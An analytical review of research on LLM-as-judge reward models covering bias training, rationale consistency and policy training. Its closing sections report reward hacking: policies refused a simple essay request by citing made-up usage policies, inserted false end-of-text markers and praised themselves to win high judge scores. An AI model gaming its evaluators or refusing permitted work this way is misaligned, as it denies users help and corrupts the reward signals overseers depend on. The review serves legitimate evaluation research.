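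Epistemic Independence Training, the method in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses only one cue, a claimed majority. The majority backs the correct answer in half of the training questions and a wrong one in the other half, so following it earns no more correct answers than guessing. The split is even because a cue that always marked the wrong answer would be as useful to a judge as one that always marked the right answer.

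They also change the reward. A correct answer earns 1. When the claimed majority is wrong, resisting it earns a bonus of γ₁ and following it incurs a penalty of γ₁. When the majority is right, agreeing with it earns no bonus and disagreeing incurs a penalty of γ₂. Writing the reasoning in the required format also earns a small reward.

The researchers argue that the best policy under this reward is to ignore the majority, but that depends on the values of γ₁ and γ₂. If both are 0.5 and a model can't tell which of two answers is right, always following the majority earns an average of 0.25, guessing at random earns 0.375 and always opposing the majority earns 0.5. The three strategies earn the same only when γ₂ is twice γ₁. The balanced data already makes the majority cue uninformative, and the extra reward can make it useful again.

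In practice, the model didn't simply start rejecting majority views. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on two-option exam questions in subjects it had not trained on.

| Cue | Accuracy, cue backs wrong answer | Robustness, cue backs wrong answer | Accuracy, cue backs right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority (trained) | 70.1 → 83.3 | 63.6 → 80.0 | 83.8 → 91.9 |
| False authority | 73.1 → 75.6 | 68.5 → 72.9 | 82.5 → 87.9 |
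| Distraction | 45.9 → 85.0 | 40.6 → 79.7 | 78.8 → 77.5 |

The training also raised accuracy on these questions without any cue, from 77.0% to 84.4%. When the majority was wrong, the trained 4B model scored 83.3%, while the much larger Qwen3-14B scored 75.2% without the training. Part of the improvement comes from fewer errors overall, but the gain with a wrong majority was almost twice the gain without a cue.

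The training questions needed a balance of right and wrong majorities. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a version only on questions where the majority was wrong, its robustness to wrong majorities rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but its robustness to right ones fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. It had learned to go against the cue, as the judge trained on GPT-4o's biased answers apparently did. Without the extra reward, robustness to wrong majorities reached only 65.8%.

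The starting figures are doubtful for the distraction result, a 39-point gain that appears to show excellent transfer to a cue not used in training. The untrained model's distraction scores are nearly identical on the test and validation subjects, although the two sets contain different questions and its accuracy without a cue differs by 11 points between them. One set of figures may have ended up in both tables. On the validation questions, robustness to distraction rose by 29.7 points. On two other benchmarks, a medical exam and a test of everyday situations, the same model already resisted distraction well and gained only 0.3 and 4.3 points. The 1.7B model's robustness on the test subjects rose by 6.2 points. Robustness probably does transfer to this cue, but by much less than 39 points in most settings.

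Position bias did not improve. When the correct answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%, and robustness fell from 38.6% to 36.4%. A model trained by imitation on the same majority data reached 65.6% robustness. Training against a false claim in the prompt evidently doesn't teach a model to ignore the order of the options, so a judge would need balanced examples of each kind of cue that matters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues have tested the method only on multiple-choice questions with a known answer, and name open-ended judging as a next step.

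## Whether the written reasons are sound, and what happens when a model is trained on the verdicts

Bias tests and rewards for correct verdicts don't measure a judge's reasons, so a judge can do well on either for a bad reason. For example, a judge might pick the correct answer "0.9 > 0.11" only because it is shorter. It gets full reward on that pair but will choose wrongly on the next pair where the shorter answer is false.

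### RM-R1's sickle-cell example

Chen, Li and colleagues compare two judgments of the same pair of answers to show what RM-R1's reasoning adds. Both answers respond to a user who asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One is a bare list of 11 symptoms. The other introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms and suggests consulting a healthcare provider.

The 14B Qwen version of RM-R1 and a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating reasoning traces, each compared a bare list of a disease's symptoms with another answer. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote a rubric of relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%), with nothing on accuracy, and chose the bare list as clear and comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight. It wrote that skin lesions and vision loss, both on the bare list, are not typical of the disease,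 and chose the other answer. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that RM-R1 judges answers by their content and the other version by superficial features such as the number of symptoms.

RM-R1's reasons are weaker than they look. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can block small blood vessels in the eye. The bare list also includes jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two classic signs that the other answer leaves out. A better argument for RM-R1's choice, which its evaluation doesn't make, is that only the longer answer lists pain, the most characteristic symptom, as a symptom in its own right. The verdict may well be right, but part of the reasoning given for it is wrong, and a reward based only on the verdict can't detect that error.

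Length may also have helped, since RM-R1 credited the longer answer for added explanation or context under all four items of its rubric. The other judge picked the shorter answer and wrote that the explanation of the disease might be unnecessary.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how many of the reasons people gave for a preference a judge also gives, which it calls rationale consistency. It uses 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, where human experts had explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 broke each explanation into three to seven specific points and dropped vague remarks. The judge lists its five most important reasons before its verdict. Another language model then matches each human point with at most one of the judge's reasons and scores the match from 0 to 1. For each comparison,

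consistency = (sum of the match scores) / (number of human points),

and the final figure is the average over all comparisons.

In one comparison, a user wants ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotators preferred the second set of ads, noting that the first never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that the second omits the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the second set. But o3 gave three of the annotators' four points, for a consistency of 75%, while o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini listed the emoji and clear labels as strengths and relied on the heading's statement that the ads met the limit.

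Across 19 recent models, accuracy and consistency generally rise together, but there are large exceptions. o3-mini is about as accurate as o3, yet its consistency is almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash is likewise much less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro. Even the best models recover only about 40% of the points humans made.

That doesn't mean 60% of their reasons are bad, because a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotators didn't mention, and one that gives five reasons can't cover a list of seven. The measure is better suited to ranking judges, and the rankings are fairly stable. Using DeepSeek-R1 for the matching barely changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

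The paper describes correct verdicts with poor reasons as "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model hides its real goals during training. These results don't show that, since a habit of relying on surface cues would explain them. High consistency also wouldn't prove that the reasons led to the verdict, because a judge could decide first and then list the reasons a person would probably give.

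### Rewarding the reasons

The same paper trained judges with GRPO on a combined reward. A wrong verdict earns 0. A correct one earns the average precision of the judge's reasons, a measure from search engines that gives more credit when the matches come early in the list. Suppose the annotators made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons each match one of them. One of the first one reasons is a match, and two of the first three, so the reward is

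(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42.

If the first two reasons had matched, the reward would have been 0.5. Extra reasons at the end of the list never lower it, so the judge can raise its reward by adding guesses. The consistency test limits this by allowing only five reasons. The group also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

The table shows rationale consistency, in percent, before and after training.

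| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse on both sets, although the judge learned to pick the right answer just as well as with the combined reward. RM-R1 and J1 also learn from correct verdicts, so their reasons may have worsened too, but the paper didn't measure the consistency of either. The combined reward raised consistency by 12.1 points on HelpSteer3, the source of its training data. On creative writing the gain was only 1.4 points, too little to mean much with 207 comparisons, so the main benefit there was avoiding the decline caused by training on verdicts alone.

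DeepSeek-R1 also checked the reasons for flaws. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons that mentioned only style, such as format or length, also became much more common. With the combined reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared and style-only reasons returned to near their starting level.

Verdict-only training could make a judge more biased towards style, but these changes are only in what the judge writes, so they don't show that it does. RM-Bench's chat pairs are better evidence, since style bias has been worst there. Compared with verdict-only training, the combined reward raised chat accuracy from 72.3 to 75.7 for the 14B judge and from 68.7 to 74.9 for the 30B one. The comparison doesn't separate Easy pairs from Hard ones, so the effect on the style gap is unknown. The method also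 needs careful human explanations for its training pairs, which makes it expensive to scale up.

### Training policies on reasoning judges

A fixed test covers only the biases that someone thought of, but a policy in training can find others that the judge rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, point out that the papers on DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 and JudgeLRM showed gains on fixed benchmarks but did not systematically study policy training. The closest evidence on policy training comes from judges trained in a similar way.

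*Reward Reasoning Model* used its 32B judge to train a 7B policy on questions without reference answers. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge compared each answer with four of the others, chosen at random. The wins and losses were converted into rewards using Elo ratings, as in chess. The policy's accuracy rose steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions. Padding can't raise these scores, because answers are checked against known correct ones. But the experiment didn't train a policy with a scalar reward model for comparison, so it doesn't show that the judge's reasoning was necessary.

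The group also had three judges label pairs of answers to 80,000 prompts, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to difficult requests, the trained model's score rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with the 7B reasoning judge's and 55.4 with the 32B reasoning judge's. The margins of error for GPT-4o and the 32B judge overlap. The comparison again included no scalar model, and the main text doesn't include answer lengths, so part of the gain could come from longer answers.

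*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also compared its two kinds of judge by using each to train a 30B policy. On the newer Arena-Hard v2, the policy's creative-writing score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1 with the judge that had also learned from human reasons. That 7-point difference is well outside the margins of error. On hard prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper suggests that creative requests often contain constraints, such as word limits, which a judge with better reasons is more likely to check. This experiment also lacked a scalar baseline, and the paper did not report answer lengths alongside the scores.

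### Longer answers from Think-RM

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) included both a scalar baseline and answer lengths in *Think-RM*. The judge, also called Think-RM, is an 8B model that first imitates long reasoning traces and then learns through GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts. One version names the better answer, and the other also rates how much better it is. They trained Llama 3.1 8B policies on 3,000 prompts using both versions, two judges that write short explanations, and a scalar model. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were no longer than its opponent's.

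| Judge used to train the policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 24.5 | – |
| Scalar model | 33.1 | 27.5 | +0.2% |
| Short explanations, learned from people | 40.3 | 31.9 | +5.8% |
| Short explanations, learned from a model | 41.1 | 31.7 | +4.9% |
| Think-RM, names the better answer | 47.2 | 31.6 | +23.6% |
| Think-RM, also rates the difference | 42.7 | 31.9 | +12.1% |

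The policy with the highest win rate also wrote the longest answers. Controlling for length cut its lead over the policy trained with the scalar model from 14.1 points to 4.1, and eliminated its lead of 6 to 7 points over the policies trained with short explanations. Hong, Yu and colleagues attribute the similar length-controlled results to easy training prompts, on which long and short reasoning were about equally accurate (65.0% and 64.4%).

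That explains why long reasoning didn't help, but not why it led to longer answers. Think-RM had beaten the scalar model on RM-Bench, 75.1 to 68.3, so its score on that fixed test did not predict the longer answers. Some of the extra length may be useful, since a fuller answer can be better. Even so, if a reasoning judge rewarded length less than a scalar model does, one would expect the opposite result.

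The comparison with the scalar model is confounded. The scalar model scored answers one at a time, while the other judges compared them in pairs, and the two methods use different training procedures. The scalar model was also trained on at most about 6,000 pairs, far fewer than the best scalar models. The difference between long and short reasoning is harder to attribute to the training procedure, because all four of those judges compared answers in pairs.

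### Policies that exploit the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges more directly, using OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b gave to answers. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

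The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The main reasoning judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then trained with GRPO, using the reward

1 − (predicted score − gpt-oss-120b's score)² / 81,

or −1 for an invalid score. Other reasoning judges skipped the imitation stage. The policies ended up with nearly perfect scores from the judges they trained against, but only some of them also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

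| Judge used to train the policies | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

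A judge's agreement score on a fixed test did not reliably predict how well it would work in training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the policies trained with it still learned to exploit it. Using larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the exploitation, and adding a KL penalty on the policy didn't prevent it. Longer reasoning by the judges raised the scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies. Among the 8B judges, those that wrote about 980 tokens on average produced the highest-scoring policies, followed by those that wrote 200 and then those that wrote 43.

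But the high scores came from a trick rather than good answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues found it throughout the 100 answers they inspected from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits, the model refused and cited a usage policy that it had made up to forbid the request. It then marked the response as finished and added a note calling the refusal correct. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and adding rules aimed at this trick did not stop it.

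The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard v2. The policy scored 89.6 on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2 and below o3 at 92.4. Training another Llama policy with a pairwise reasoning judge took about six times as long. That policy scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. It inserted false end-of-text markers, added requirements that its own answer met, and repeatedly praised itself. Policies trained from Qwen models with the pointwise judges did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the problem depends partly on the starting model.

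Correcting for length would not have caught this, because the pairwise policy's scores already include Arena-Hard's style correction, which covers length and formatting. Without the correction, the policy won more than 95% of its comparisons, so most of its success came from something other than style. JudgeBiasBench has no test for invented usage policies. Generative judges can reward answers with no real content, even when prompted to reason first.

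Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reasoning of the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, to be effective. The two 4B reasoning judges agree with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often, but only the one that imitated its reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. However, that judge may have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same tricks worked on both. The policies trained with the other judges may have found tricks that gpt-oss-120b could detect. In that case, the policies trained with the imitating judge still exploited it, but gpt-oss-120b couldn't detect the exploitation.

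The study didn't test any of the four 2025 families. JudgeLRM and J1 are closest to the study's judges that skipped imitation. DeepSeek-GRM and the Qwen versions of RM-R1 first imitate judgments from models other than gpt-oss-120b, so a policy trained on verdicts from DeepSeek-GRM or RM-R1 might learn different tricks.

The other Arena-Hard gains are less likely to come from tricks like these. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before climbing sharply. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trained its policy for only 90 steps. The Arena-Hard policies in *Reward Reasoning Model* learned from a fixed set of answers, so they could not try new tricks on the judge during training.
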